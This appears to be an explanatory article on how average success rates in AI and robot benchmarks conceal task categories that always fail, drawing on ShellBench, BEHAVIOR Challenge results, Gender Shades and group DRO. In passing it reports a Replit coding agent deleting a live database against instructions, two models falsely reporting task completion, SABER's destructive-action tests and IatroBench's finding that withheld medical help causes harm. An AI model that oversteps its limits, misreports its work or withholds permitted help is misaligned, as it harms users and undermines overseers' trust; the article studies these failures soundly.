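# How average success rates hide the tasks an AI system always fails

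## What does a success rate measure?

A success rate is the share of an AI system's attempts at a set of test tasks that succeed, and it is the figure that evaluations most commonly report. A system with a high success rate can still fail every task of one kind. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI models on 157 planning tasks, most of them simulated household or laboratory procedures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first, completing 126 tasks (80.3%), but neither it nor any other model completed any of the eight tasks that required a simulated body to end up seated.

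A *trial* is one attempt by a system at one task. The *average success rate* is the number of successful trials divided by the total number of trials, across all kinds of task. A *category* is a group of tasks or situations that share a feature, such as having to end up seated, and the tester must choose that feature before reading the results. A tester who instead groups the failures together afterwards can find a category without successes in almost any system. A *zero-success category* is one in which no trial succeeded. The system's true success rate there may still be above zero, since a handful of failures can be bad luck.

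### From trials to one number

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and its makers make many decisions before any system runs. To test AI assistants on everyday errands, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) built *ShellBench* from 10,456,576 real requests that users had agreed to share. They grouped the requests by similarity and took the 250 largest clusters. A language model read 100 requests from each cluster and rejected 17 clusters as incoherent. Developers turned the remaining scenarios into tasks, each with a workspace of messy files, and human reviewers accepted or rejected the results. The finished set has 100 tasks. This is a sensible way to represent what people ask for often, but a kind of request too rare to form one of the 250 largest clusters was not selected in its own right, even if a mistake on it could do great harm.

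A success rate also depends on what counts as success. In ShellBench, a trial passes only if it meets every check on the task's list. On the 90 tasks with such lists, more than half of the checks (381 of 721) concern safety, such as whether the assistant keeps private information out of an email. One task asks for a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach, afford and eat at, and for the names of the files that support the choice. Of 846 trials, 828 picked the right restaurant but only 220 passed; 518 failed solely because the answer left out a required source. The success rate on these trials is 26% when every check counts, but it would be 98% if only the choice of restaurant did.

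*Partial credit* falls between the two. It measures the share of a task's goals that the system achieved, even if it did not complete the task. In one of Huang and colleagues' tasks, a DeepSeek model had to clean some soap and put it in the basin of a bath. The model cleaned the soap but placed it on the bath's outer fixture, so it met one of three conditions. That result scores a third under partial credit and zero under an all-or-nothing rule. Partial credit is useful for diagnosis, but it can make a total failure look like a mediocre performance, because a system that stopped at the same point in every such task would score 33% without finishing any.

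Whoever sets the success criterion must also decide whether to accept the model's own report. Huang and colleagues check the final state of the simulation independently of that report. This matters because on one task two models stopped after reporting that they were seated on a couch, but the check showed that they were not.

A score of zero is stronger evidence that a system can't do a task when it comes from more trials. Koc and colleagues tested 94 combinations of a model and a *harness*, the software through which a model reads files and takes actions. They ran each of the 100 tasks three times at each of three effort settings, for a total of 84,600 trials. Huang and colleagues ran each planning task once per model, so Astra's zero is based on eight trials. *HandsOn* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot hands, has ten trials per task and warns that 0 out of 10 does not imply a zero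 chance of success. A robot with a 10% chance of success on each trial would fail all ten about 35% of the time.

Repeated trials also make two other measures possible. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. For a system with an even chance on each independent attempt, pass@3 is 87.5% and pass^3 is 12.5%. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k because the older measure suits work like programming, where automatic tests can pick out the one good attempt, while a customer gets only the attempt that happens to come. If a task has had n trials and c successes, the estimates are:

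pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Six successes in ten trials give a pass@3 of 97% and a pass^3 of 17%. The formulas assume that an earlier attempt leaves nothing behind that could affect a later one, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out, and an agent working in a live database may well break that assumption. Extra attempts help with a task that succeeds occasionally, but when c is zero, pass@k is zero for every k.

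The last step is to pool the results into a single score. ShellBench runs the same number of trials for every task, so dividing all successes by all trials gives the same result as averaging the tasks' success rates. GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.5% pools 4,500 trials in this way. When groups differ in size, the pooling method can change which system scores higher. Huang and colleagues took 182 robot-manipulation tasks from thirteen older collections, one of which supplied 50. Claude Opus 5.5 beats Gemini 4 Argon by 47.8% to 44.0% when each task has equal weight, but Gemini 4 Argon wins by 47.4% to 44.5% when each collection does.

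Neither weighting reflects a category's *exposure*, which is how often a deployed system faces tasks of that kind. A category's *severity* is how much harm one failure in it does. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), describes a test of automatic braking that illustrates both. The Honda CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating, the second highest, for stopping for pedestrians at night in a standard test whose dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. When a dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, in a pattern like the one on road workers' clothing, the CR-V did not slow down under any of three levels of street lighting. Exposure to this failure varies, because most drivers seldom meet someone dressed like that after dark, but a driver who passes a construction site on the way home may do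 so every evening. The severity is the harm done by hitting a person at 25 miles an hour.

### Why testers report one number anyway

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the practice of reporting a single success rate, but grants that the rate is simple to compute, easy to compare across systems and a clear target for developers. It is also the right number for some decisions. For example, a buyer whose errands resemble ShellBench's, and who can redo any failed one by hand at the same small cost, hardly needs to know which errands failed. This buyer can compare systems by dividing price by success rate. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4% of trials at an estimated $0.19 each, or about $0.31 per completed errand, and GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% at $1.10 each, or about $1.76 per completed errand.

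The calculation depends on failures being equally serious, and often they are not. Rabanser and colleagues compare a database agent that returns results in the wrong order with one that deletes records without being asked. In ShellBench, 33,858 trials failed on correctness alone, 4,560 on safety alone and 9,870 on both. The pass rate counts all these failures the same way, although roughly three in ten involved failing a safety check.

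A success rate also doesn't show how the failures are spread across questions. *New Report* (2026), from the American standards agency NIST, notes that evaluators often give one accuracy figure without making clear whether it describes the questions in the benchmark or the wider population of similar questions. In NIST's example, a group of language models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of problems, one about small tables of data and one about whether arguments are logically valid. Repeated runs of the same question gave more consistent results on the table problems than on the logic problems, where the models were more likely to get a question right on one run and wrong on another. Results on the table problems also differed more from one question to the next. Someone who knows which table questions the models get wrong can give those to a person, but the 83% average doesn't show which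 ones they are.

### Three kinds of zero

A system can score zero in a category because it tries and cannot do the task, because it declines or never starts, or because it acts and does harm. Simple pass-or-fail scoring counts all three as the same failure.

Astra's failures to sit look like inability. In five of the eight tasks, it brought the simulated body within 20 centimetres of the target and issued the command to sit, but the body did not reach the required position. The attempts used a lot of computation and damaged nothing.

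Small models on ordinary laptops often never start the task. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Mingbird*, compared four harnesses for such models and found that one made no tool calls in 21 of its 72 runs. Some failures are not the system's fault. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a test of agents in business software, counts connection errors and other technical breakdowns as unsuccessful trials. That is reasonable, since the work did not get done, but a tester who finds a success rate of zero should rule out a broken connection before drawing conclusions about the model.

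Declining to answer is different again, because it may be the best thing a system can do. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on a test of factual questions. Their success rates were similar, at 22% and 24%, but the first model declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 26% wrong, while the second declined 1% and got 75% wrong. The accompanying paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), explains that such scores reward guessing because, if a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score. The paper's survey of popular evaluations found that the vast majority grade this way.

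Some newer tests distinguish wrong answers from refusals. The October 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' factual test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, subtracts points for wrong answers but not for refusals. It also reports how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not give a right one. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, while Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate of wrong answers in those cases, at 4%. A buyer who worries about confident errors might reasonably choose a different model from one who wants the most correct answers.

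Of the reasons an AI system may always fail a task, harmful action is the one that is a safety failure in itself. Rabanser and colleagues recount that in July 2025, a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live company database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents 716 tasks built to provoke errors of this type, such as resetting a whole database where a small change would do. It records whether a run did damage separately from whether it ended in completion, a refusal on safety grounds or a failure of ability. A test that recorded only completion would count a run as a success even if the agent did damage along the way. The best of the 13 models tested completed only 31.0% of the tasks safely.

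Inability and refusal become safety failures when someone relies on the task being done. The Honda's only error was failing to brake, which endangers a road worker to the extent that the driver has left the braking to the car. The evidence from medicine is more systematic. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools on consultations between doctors, and estimated that following the advice directly could cause severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. The estimate assumes that the clinician relies on the advice and applies it as it stands.

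*IatroBench* (2026) scores harm from withheld medical help separately from harm from wrong help, and all six models tested had a higher average harm score for withheld help. Claude Opus averaged 0.79 for withheld help and 0.16 for wrong help, while Llama 4 Maverick averaged 2.28 and 0.60. Claude Opus also did the scoring, so the exact gaps are somewhat uncertain, but their direction agrees with the larger study.

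A high success rate therefore doesn't show when the average hides a category of tasks in which every trial fails, or when such a failure matters for safety. The danger depends partly on how often such tasks come up and how much harm failure does. It also depends on whether anyone knows about the failure, because people can plan around a task that a system never completes more easily than around one that it completes most of the time.

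## How does averaging hide a category that always fails?

An average success rate is a weighted sum. If a category makes up a share w of the trials and the system succeeds in a fraction s of them, the category adds w × s to the average:

average = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

A category that always fails adds nothing to the average success rate. If it makes up a share w of the trials and the system succeeds at everything else, the average is 1 − w. A category that makes up 2% of trials can therefore fail every time while the average is 98%.

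By the same arithmetic, if the average is A, the system can't have failed every task in a category that makes up more than 1 − A of the test. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes a set of 500 programming tasks, 45 of which need more than an hour's work. A model could fail all 45 and still score 91%. By September 2026 the best model scored 97.0%, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. It failed 15 tasks, so it must have solved at least 30 of the 45 long ones, but it could still have failed every task in a category of 15 or fewer.

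An invented example shows how this affects a developer's incentives. An office agent attempts 1,000 tasks. Most are routine, some are harder, and 20 are irreversible actions such as deleting records or sending payments. The last column shows the harm done, assuming a failed irreversible action does 100 times as much harm as any other failure.

| Category | Tasks | Success rate | Successes | Failures | Harm |
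|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 95% | 855 | 45 | 45 |
| Harder | 80 | 90% | 72 | 8 | 8 |
| Irreversible | 20 | 0% | 0 | 20 | 2,000 |
| All | 1,000 | 92.7% | 927 | 73 | 2,053 |

Raising the success rate on routine tasks from 95% to 97.5% would add 2.25 points to the 92.7% average, while completely fixing the irreversible actions would add only 2.0. A developer judged on the average therefore has slightly more reason to improve the routine tasks. But the irreversible actions cause about 97% of the harm, so the routine improvement would reduce total harm by about 1%.

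Giving the three categories equal weight produces a mean of 61.7%, which is low enough to cause alarm. But that figure depends on how the tester divides the tasks into categories. If the tester split the routine tasks into two categories, each with a 95% success rate, the equal-weight mean would rise to 70% even though the agent had not changed.

### When the mix of tasks changes

The average depends on each category's share of the work, so it can rise even if the system doesn't improve. Suppose a system completes 95% of routine tasks and no hard ones. If hard tasks make up 10% of its work, its average is 85.5%. If their share falls to 2%, the average rises to 93.1%. This can easily happen, since people tend to stop asking for things that never work.

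In practice, the mix of tasks shifts over time. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,156 pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) from five AI agents. Project maintainers accepted 82.1% of the documentation changes but only 66.1% of the new features. Between the early and late parts of the study period, documentation's share of Claude Code's pull requests fell by 23.0 percentage points, and the share of new features rose by 18.4. That shift would tend to lower Claude Code's overall acceptance rate even if it got no worse at either kind of task, though the sample includes only 139 of its pull requests. Devin's acceptance rate rose by about 0.77 percentage points a week even as its work shifted towards features, so the trend may understate its improvement. Acceptance is an imperfect measure of skill, because maintainers may be less strict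 about documentation.

Benchmark makers also change the mix of tasks, sometimes for good reasons. OpenAI's 500 programming tasks are the ones that human reviewers found sound in a larger set, and one existing agent's score roughly doubled on the smaller set. Some of the omitted tasks had been impossible, so failing them didn't measure the agent's ability. OpenAI later dropped the smaller set too, and its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports two major remaining problems. Leaving out tasks can also make a model look better than it is. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page of results on the same benchmark, discusses the case of a model that solves none of the excluded tasks and all of the others.

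A difference in the mix of tasks can even reverse a comparison between two systems, which is called *Simpson's paradox*. Karl Pearson and Udny Yule noticed the effect around 1900, and it is named after Edward Simpson, who described it in a 1951 paper. *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research* (Bonovas and Piovani, 2023) illustrates it with two treatments for kidney stones, open surgery and removal through a small puncture in the skin.

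| Stones | Open surgery | Puncture |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) |
| Large or multiple | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) |

Open surgery did better on both kinds of stone but worse overall, because three quarters of its patients had the difficult kind. Averaging can hide a category that always fails in the same way. The system above completes 95% of routine tasks and no hard ones, and hard tasks make up 2% of its work. A rival completes 97% of routine tasks and half of the hard ones, but hard tasks make up 10% of its work. The rival is better at both kinds of task but averages 92.3%, while the system that always fails the hard ones averages 93.1%.

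This reversal can't happen when both systems attempt the same tasks equally often, because each task then has the same weight in both averages. The risk is mainly in records of real use, where people choose which system gets which job.

Splitting the results doesn't guarantee the right conclusion either. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, compared AI-written pull requests that listed a co-author, usually a human, with those that did not. Across five agents, maintainers merged 53.8% of the co-authored requests and 79.8% of the others, which makes human help look harmful. But for four of the five agents, maintainers merged the co-authored requests more often. The pooled figures were misleading because Codex supplied 65% of all requests, had a high merge rate and rarely listed a co-author.

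The advantage of co-authorship also mostly disappeared. For Devin, it fell from 33.5 points to 1.6 when Yu and colleagues compared requests within the same project. For Copilot, it fell from 41.2 points to 4.8 when they also excluded requests with only one saved change, many of which were unfinished drafts. That last comparison included only 38 requests that Copilot made alone, so co-authorship could still have a moderate benefit. Splitting the results by agent had corrected one wrong conclusion, but it also made co-authorship look much more helpful than these comparisons support.

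Pooling can also hide an effect without reversing it. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a language model to be less biased about one attribute makes it more biased about others. The pooled scores showed no such increase, but separating ambiguous questions from clear ones showed that bias about physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability had become significantly worse on the ambiguous ones.

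### Scores that soften a zero

Partial credit distorts a single category's score more than it distorts the average. If the office agent earned half credit for every irreversible action it failed to complete, its average would rise by only one point, to 93.7%, but its score for irreversible actions would go from 0% to 50%.

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 AI agents on 97 data-analysis projects, most of them set in factories. In 18 of the projects, a check shows that the obvious next analysis would be invalid, so the correct route is to change course. For instance, the data may show that a manufacturing process is unstable, which rules out the standard calculation of how well it meets its specifications. On their first attempts, ten of the 13 agents did not follow the correct route in any of the 18 projects. Together, the 13 agents followed it in 6 of 234 first attempts,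 and in 216 they went ahead with the specification calculation anyway.

Those ten agents nevertheless averaged between 0.40 and 0.65 on the benchmark's graded score across all 97 projects. The score is a harmonic mean of marks for choosing the right methods, avoiding unnecessary ones, getting the numbers right and making the right decisions. A low mark reduces a harmonic mean more than an ordinary average, but an agent that earned full marks for methods and numbers and made only a third of its decisions correctly would still score 0.67 before deductions. Counting decisions alone would not help much, because 248 of the 300 decisions call for carrying on. An agent that got all of those right but never stopped or changed course when it should have would be right 83% of the time.

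The zeros depend on a strict rule that an agent fails the route if it runs a forbidden calculation, even if its final report leaves out the result. Experts read 32 reports from projects in which an agent had carried on when it shouldn't have. In 15 of them, the agent had withheld the invalid result or used an acceptable substitute, so the agents' conclusions were better than their routes. The other 17 reports relied on invalid evidence.

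Best-of-k scoring, or pass@k, leaves a zero-success category at zero but raises the scores of the other categories. With three independent attempts at each task, the office agent would complete nearly all its routine and harder tasks at least once, and its average would rise from 92.7% to 98.0% even though it would still fail every irreversible action. Retrying makes little sense for those actions, since a second attempt doesn't restore the deleted records.

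Averaging across benchmarks makes a failing category even harder to see. If the office agent's test were one of ten in an index with equal weights, irreversible actions would make up 0.2% of the index, so fixing them completely would raise it by only 0.2 points. Results can also vary widely within one benchmark. On the business-software test in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Claude Opus 4.6 averages 32.1%, but its success rate is 68.6% in retail and 8.3% in car insurance.

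Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with other qualities would make rare catastrophic harm even harder to see. They argue that an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% should not get a high safety score just because the harm is rare.

### Fixed and scattered failures

Two systems with the same average success rate can fail in very different ways. Suppose one always fails the same 10% of tasks and always completes the rest, while another has a 10% chance of failing any task on any attempt. Both average 90%. Over five attempts at each task, the first system succeeds every time on 90% of tasks (its pass^5), and the second on about 59% (0.9^5). The first succeeds at least once on 90% of tasks (its pass@5), and the second on over 99.9%. A pass^k far below pass@k therefore suggests that success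 depends heavily on chance, as *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes.

A similar contrast occurs in real systems. *One Success Isn't Reliability* includes 20 attempts at each of 507 tasks. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 have nearly the same average success rate, at 58.3% and 57.4%. But Astra succeeded on all 20 attempts at 46.9% of the tasks, while Kimi K3 did so at only 17.6%. These figures imply that on the remaining tasks, Astra succeeded about a fifth of the time and Kimi K3 about half the time. Kimi K3 completed 93.9% of the tasks at least once, so it can do most of them, but a user can rarely count on it to succeed every time. Astra's failures are more concentrated in particular tasks, although it sometimes succeeds at those too.

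Rabanser and colleagues point out that when failures fall on a fixed and identifiable set of tasks, people can do those tasks themselves and leave the rest to the agent. If a person took over the office agent's 20 irreversible actions, the agent would complete 94.6% of its remaining tasks, and the harm would fall from 2,053 units to 53. Without this split, fixed failures do more harm than scattered ones in this example. If the same 73 failures were spread evenly over all 1,000 tasks, only one or two irreversible actions would fail, and the expected harm would be about 218 units.

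Dividing the work also depends on recognizing the tasks in time. If a filter sent 18 of the 20 irreversible actions to a person and let two through, those two would cause 200 units of harm, about four fifths of the remaining harm. Deletions and payments are fairly easy to recognize from the request. Other failures may be just as consistent but have no visible feature in common. In that case, a list of the benchmark tasks that a system always fails is little help in recognizing new tasks it will fail.

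### How researchers began splitting results by group

The best-known example of an average hiding poor results for one group comes from face analysis. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs' overall error rates ranged from 6.3% to 12.1%, but their error rates were 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the faces and at least 61% of each program's errors.

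Splitting the results by gender or skin color alone would have understated the problem. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for women and 12.9% for darker-skinned people, but 20.8% for darker-skinned women. IJB-A, an existing benchmark of faces released by the US government, would have hidden more of the problem because only 4.4% of the people in it were darker-skinned women. IBM's program would have scored about 95% on that mix of people instead of 88%, given the error rates that Buolamwini and Gebru measured.

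Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, tested the three companies again and added two more, Amazon and Kairos. The original three had updated their products within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos had overall error rates of 8.66% and 6.60%, but 31.37% and 22.50% for darker-skinned women. The contrast suggests that publishing separate results for each group pushed companies to act, though five companies are too few to be sure.

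Skin type and sex are attributes a tester would think to check. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) showed that the important groups may have no labels at all. They studied a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and measured its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The overall AUC was 0.87. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Patients with drains made up 80% of the cases and were already being treated, so the model did worst on the untreated patients, who most needed to be found.

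The same researchers examined a model that found 98.1% of hip fractures. It found only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which made up 6% of fractures but about a third of those it missed. None of these groups has a success rate near zero, but the same arithmetic can hide a category that always fails.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) describes a case closer to total failure. Sagawa and colleagues trained models to tell water birds from land birds in pictures where water birds usually appeared against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a water bird on land. One model reached 93.8% accuracy on average but 6.7% on its worst group, apparently because it had learned to rely on the background. When they trained a model to minimize its error on the worst group instead of its average error, a method called *group DRO*, worst-group accuracy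 rose to 86.0% and average accuracy fell to 93.2%.

Group DRO worked well only when combined with a restriction that kept the model from fitting its training pictures perfectly. If a model makes no errors in training, it has no worst group for group DRO to improve. In a test with photographs of celebrities, group DRO without that restriction reached 41.1% worst-group accuracy, the same as ordinary training.

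Group DRO also requires a group label for each training example. Later methods need fewer labels, but *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that they still tend to assume someone can define the groups, which is difficult when hospital records are incomplete. Similarly, *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that splitting test results by recorded patient attributes will miss a failure caused by an unrecorded property of the image.

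## What do robot results show when split by task?

Robot tests are useful for finding categories that always fail, because each task is a category that the testers chose before any robot ran. Much of the evidence comes from the BEHAVIOR Challenge, an annual contest in which teams program a simulated two-armed robot to do housework. In detailed results from two of the leading 2026 teams, the robots failed every attempt at about one task in ten, but most of their failures were on tasks they finished in other attempts.

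### The 2025 contest

BEHAVIOR Challenge (2025) set 50 tasks that included cooking, cleaning, tidying and installing things. It supplied 200 demonstrations of each task, recorded by people steering the simulated robot. The trials used the same tasks, but the robot and the objects started in new positions.

Each task has a list of goal conditions. A trial is a complete success only if the robot meets all of them within the time limit, which in 2025 was twice the average time a person took. The contest ranks teams by partial credit at the end of each trial, averaged over each task's trials and then over all tasks.

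Robot Learning Collective, a small independent team, won with a partial-credit score of 0.26. It completed 62 (12.4%) of the 500 trials that the organizers had held back for the final ranking. The runner-up, a team from Nvidia, completed 57. *Openpi Comet* (Qu, Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the runner-up's paper, reports that the team completed 22 of the 50 tasks. Assuming this means the team succeeded at each of the 22 in at least one held-out trial, it failed every trial of the other 28 tasks, which account for 280 of its 443 failures.

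Training on more tasks left fewer tasks with no successes. When Qu and colleagues trained a separate model on each task's demonstrations, only two tasks had any successes. A model trained on seven tasks succeeded on more of them, and models trained on ten and then all 50 did better still.

Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak (2025), in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model*, report that the tasks the winning robot never completed were not generally impossible. They usually contained either one step that required very high precision, which the people steering the robot also found hard, or a strict sequence slightly beyond the model's abilities. Long tasks were harder to complete, but length alone did not stop the robot from making progress.

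If a robot always fails one required step, its success rate on the whole task is zero. Suppose a task has ten goal conditions, and the robot meets each of nine 95% of the time but never meets the tenth. It will never complete the task, but its partial credit will average 85.5%.

Some repeated failures had a simpler cause. The demonstrations showed only successful attempts, so they contained almost no examples of someone reopening the gripper after closing it on empty air. As a result, a robot that missed an object tended to get stuck with its gripper shut. Larchenko and colleagues added a rule that opened the gripper if it was closed at a stage when it was never closed in the demonstrations. This roughly doubled the success rate on selected tasks where missed grasps were common.

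### The 2026 contest

The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge doubled the number of tasks to 100 and set them in seven simulated homes. The organizers held back 20 trials per task and cut the time limit to 1.5 times the human average. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the official results of the top six teams. The winner, The North Star, completed 48.2% of the held-out trials and had a partial-credit score of 0.683. He, Ye and colleagues came second, with 41.2% and 0.615.

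Results improved a lot in one year. On the 50 tasks carried over from 2025, He and colleagues completed 38.1% of their own test trials, despite a shorter time limit. The previous year's winner had completed 12.4% of its held-out trials on those tasks.

He and colleagues also published results for every task from three rounds of ten trials. Eight of the 100 tasks had no success in any of the 30 trials:

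- picking up toys
- putting up Christmas decorations
- getting organized for work
- cleaning up a desk
- cleaning a trumpet
- making pizza
- clearing up branches and twigs
- polishing shoes

Several of these tasks involve arranging or collecting many objects, and the robot often completed part of the work. It averaged 45% partial credit for the toys and 49% for the Christmas decorations. It received no credit in any of the trumpet trials.

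Only two tasks, picking up trash and storing honey, succeeded in all 30 trials. The remaining 90 succeeded in some trials. In each round of ten trials, between 15 and 20 tasks never succeeded, so a single round would have made the number of tasks that always fail look about twice as large. For example, installing smoke detectors failed in all of the first 20 trials, then succeeded in two of the last ten.

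*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes the system that came fourth. Over ten public trials per task, it completed 45.4% of trials but failed all ten on 12 tasks. These figures probably overstate the performance of the system that competed, because the team selected the records from several batches of trials and used a larger supervising model than the one it could submit. The submitted version completed 32% of the official held-out trials.

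Only three tasks had no successful trials with either system: getting organized for work, cleaning up a desk and making pizza. The fourth-placed system cleaned the trumpet in four of ten trials. It also installed the smoke detectors in all ten trials, while the runner-up's system did so in only two of 30. So most of the zero success rates reflect the limits of a particular system, and a different system may be able to do the task.

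The 2025 winners' new entry had similar results. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) reports that their robot-control model earned no partial credit on eight tasks. The team also tried GPT-6 Astra on 14 tasks that were hard for the robot-control model. GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.639 partial credit, compared with 0.108 for the robot-control model. Choosing tasks on which the robot-control model had done badly may exaggerate the gap, but probably not by much, given its size.

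Using a second system to cover the first one's failures can take a lot of time and computation. In a separate test cited by He and colleagues, Astra controlled the robot on all 100 tasks. Preparation and execution took an average of more than 400 minutes and 70 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per task.

The table compares the three systems with counts of the tasks they always failed. The last column gives the share of all failed trials that came from those tasks.

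| System | Trials completed | Trials per task | Tasks with no success | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues, 2025 | 11.4% | 10 | 28 of 50 | 63% |
| He and colleagues, 2026 | 40.9% | 30 | 8 of 100 | 14% |
| *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, 2026 | 45.4% | 10 | 12 of 100 | 22% |

Most of the runner-up's failures in 2025 came from tasks it never completed, while most failures in 2026 came from tasks that sometimes succeeded. Chopping an onion, for example, worked in 14 of the 30 trials that He and colleagues ran. A household could stop asking the robot to make pizza, but it could not easily predict whether the robot would manage to chop the next onion.

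He and colleagues also recalculated the completion rate using the best result for each starting setup from all their past evaluations, which used various versions of the system. The rate rose from 40.9% to 79.5%. BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) bans entries assembled this way, since a user can't pick the best attempt afterwards. But the calculation suggests that much of the shortfall comes from inconsistency, and that some version of the system could handle most of the setups.

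Changes that raise a system's average success rate can also reduce the number of tasks it never completes. The fourth-placed team first used a single model for all tasks, which completed 27.2% of trials and never succeeded on 30 tasks. Choosing a model for each task raised the completion rate to 40.6% and reduced the number of tasks with no success to 20. Adding a supervising model that diagnosed mistakes and suggested corrections raised the rate to 45.4% and reduced that number to 12.

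Retrying often doesn't fix a mistake that a robot makes consistently. The same team tested a real robot making pour-over coffee and measured how often it recovered after failing at either of two steps with the filter. When the robot just tried again, it recovered in 14 of 100 trials at one step and 8 of 100 at the other. With an added component that took account of what the robot had just done, it recovered in 94 trials at the first step and 82 at the second.

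### Failures within a task

The choice of category also affects what these results show. The fourth-placed system completed all ten trials of cooking hot dogs and all ten of making microwave popcorn, but only two of cooking bacon and none of making pizza. If the contest had reported a single result for cooking, the successes with hot dogs and popcorn would have hidden the failure with pizza.

Even a single task may be too broad a category. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* reports that in seven of the ten public bacon trials, the tray was on the lower shelf of the fridge, about 41 centimetres below its position in all 199 training demonstrations. In three rounds of ten trials, the runner-up's system cooked the bacon once, three times and once. The fourth-placed system cooked it in two of ten trials.

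Those results would be expected if the robots fail whenever the tray is on the lower shelf, since only three trials had it anywhere else. The totals can't confirm this explanation, because they don't show which trials succeeded. If it is right, the success rate of about 20% for bacon hides a rate of zero for the lower shelf and a much higher rate for the other. A household could then get its bacon cooked more often by moving the tray to the other shelf.

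### The case for partial credit

The BEHAVIOR Challenge ranks teams by partial credit, and its organizers have a reasonable argument for doing so. Its *Challenge Leaderboard* describes partial credit as a smoother and more reliable way to compare robots than complete success, because it rewards meaningful progress even when a robot doesn't finish a task.

The 2025 results partly support this. The top three teams completed 62, 57 and 54 of the 500 held-out trials, and differences that small could easily be luck. Their partial-credit scores were 0.260, 0.251 and 0.159, which makes it much clearer that the third team was behind. Partial credit was less useful at the bottom of the table, where five teams completed no public trials. Four of them also scored zero for partial credit, and the fifth scored 0.0019.

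Ranking by completed trials would not have changed the order of the top five teams in 2025 or the top six in 2026. By 2026, though, the leading teams' completion rates ranged from 28.9% to 48.2%, high enough to compare teams usefully by complete successes.

Partial credit still helps researchers working on the hardest tasks because it can show where a new approach is making progress. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) tested a new system on six tasks from the 2025 contest that earlier entries had struggled with. The North Star's 2025 entry had scored zero on five of them and 20% on the sixth. The new system scored between 9% and 100%, averaging 46.5%.

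But partial credit doesn't show whether a robot ever finished a task. The fourth-placed system never finished 12 of its tasks, yet it earned partial credit on ten of them, including 65% for assembling gift baskets. It scored 84% for storing food but finished that task in only one of ten trials. The second-placed system averaged 71% for sorting vegetables and finished that task in one of 30 trials.

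Partial credit is therefore a reasonable way to choose between weak robots, but a poor guide to which tasks a robot can be trusted to finish. The value of an unfinished job also depends on the job. A robot that puts away 70% of the vegetables has saved someone some work, but one that completes most of the steps for installing a smoke detector may have provided no protection from fire.

### Other robot tests

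With only ten trials per task, a tester can easily mistake a low success rate for zero. *A careful examination of large behavior models for multitask dexterous manipulation* (2026), a study from Toyota Research Institute, used 50 trials of each real-world task and about 200 of most simulated ones for each robot-control model and set of conditions. In total, it included 1,800 real trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones. A robot that succeeds 10% of the time has about a 0.5% chance of failing 50 independent trials in a row.

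The study compared models first trained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations of many tasks with models trained on a single task. The comparisons were blind and randomized, so testers were less likely to give a favored model easier setups. The researchers also varied conditions such as lighting and object positions to test robustness. Overall, training on many tasks made the robots more successful and more robust.

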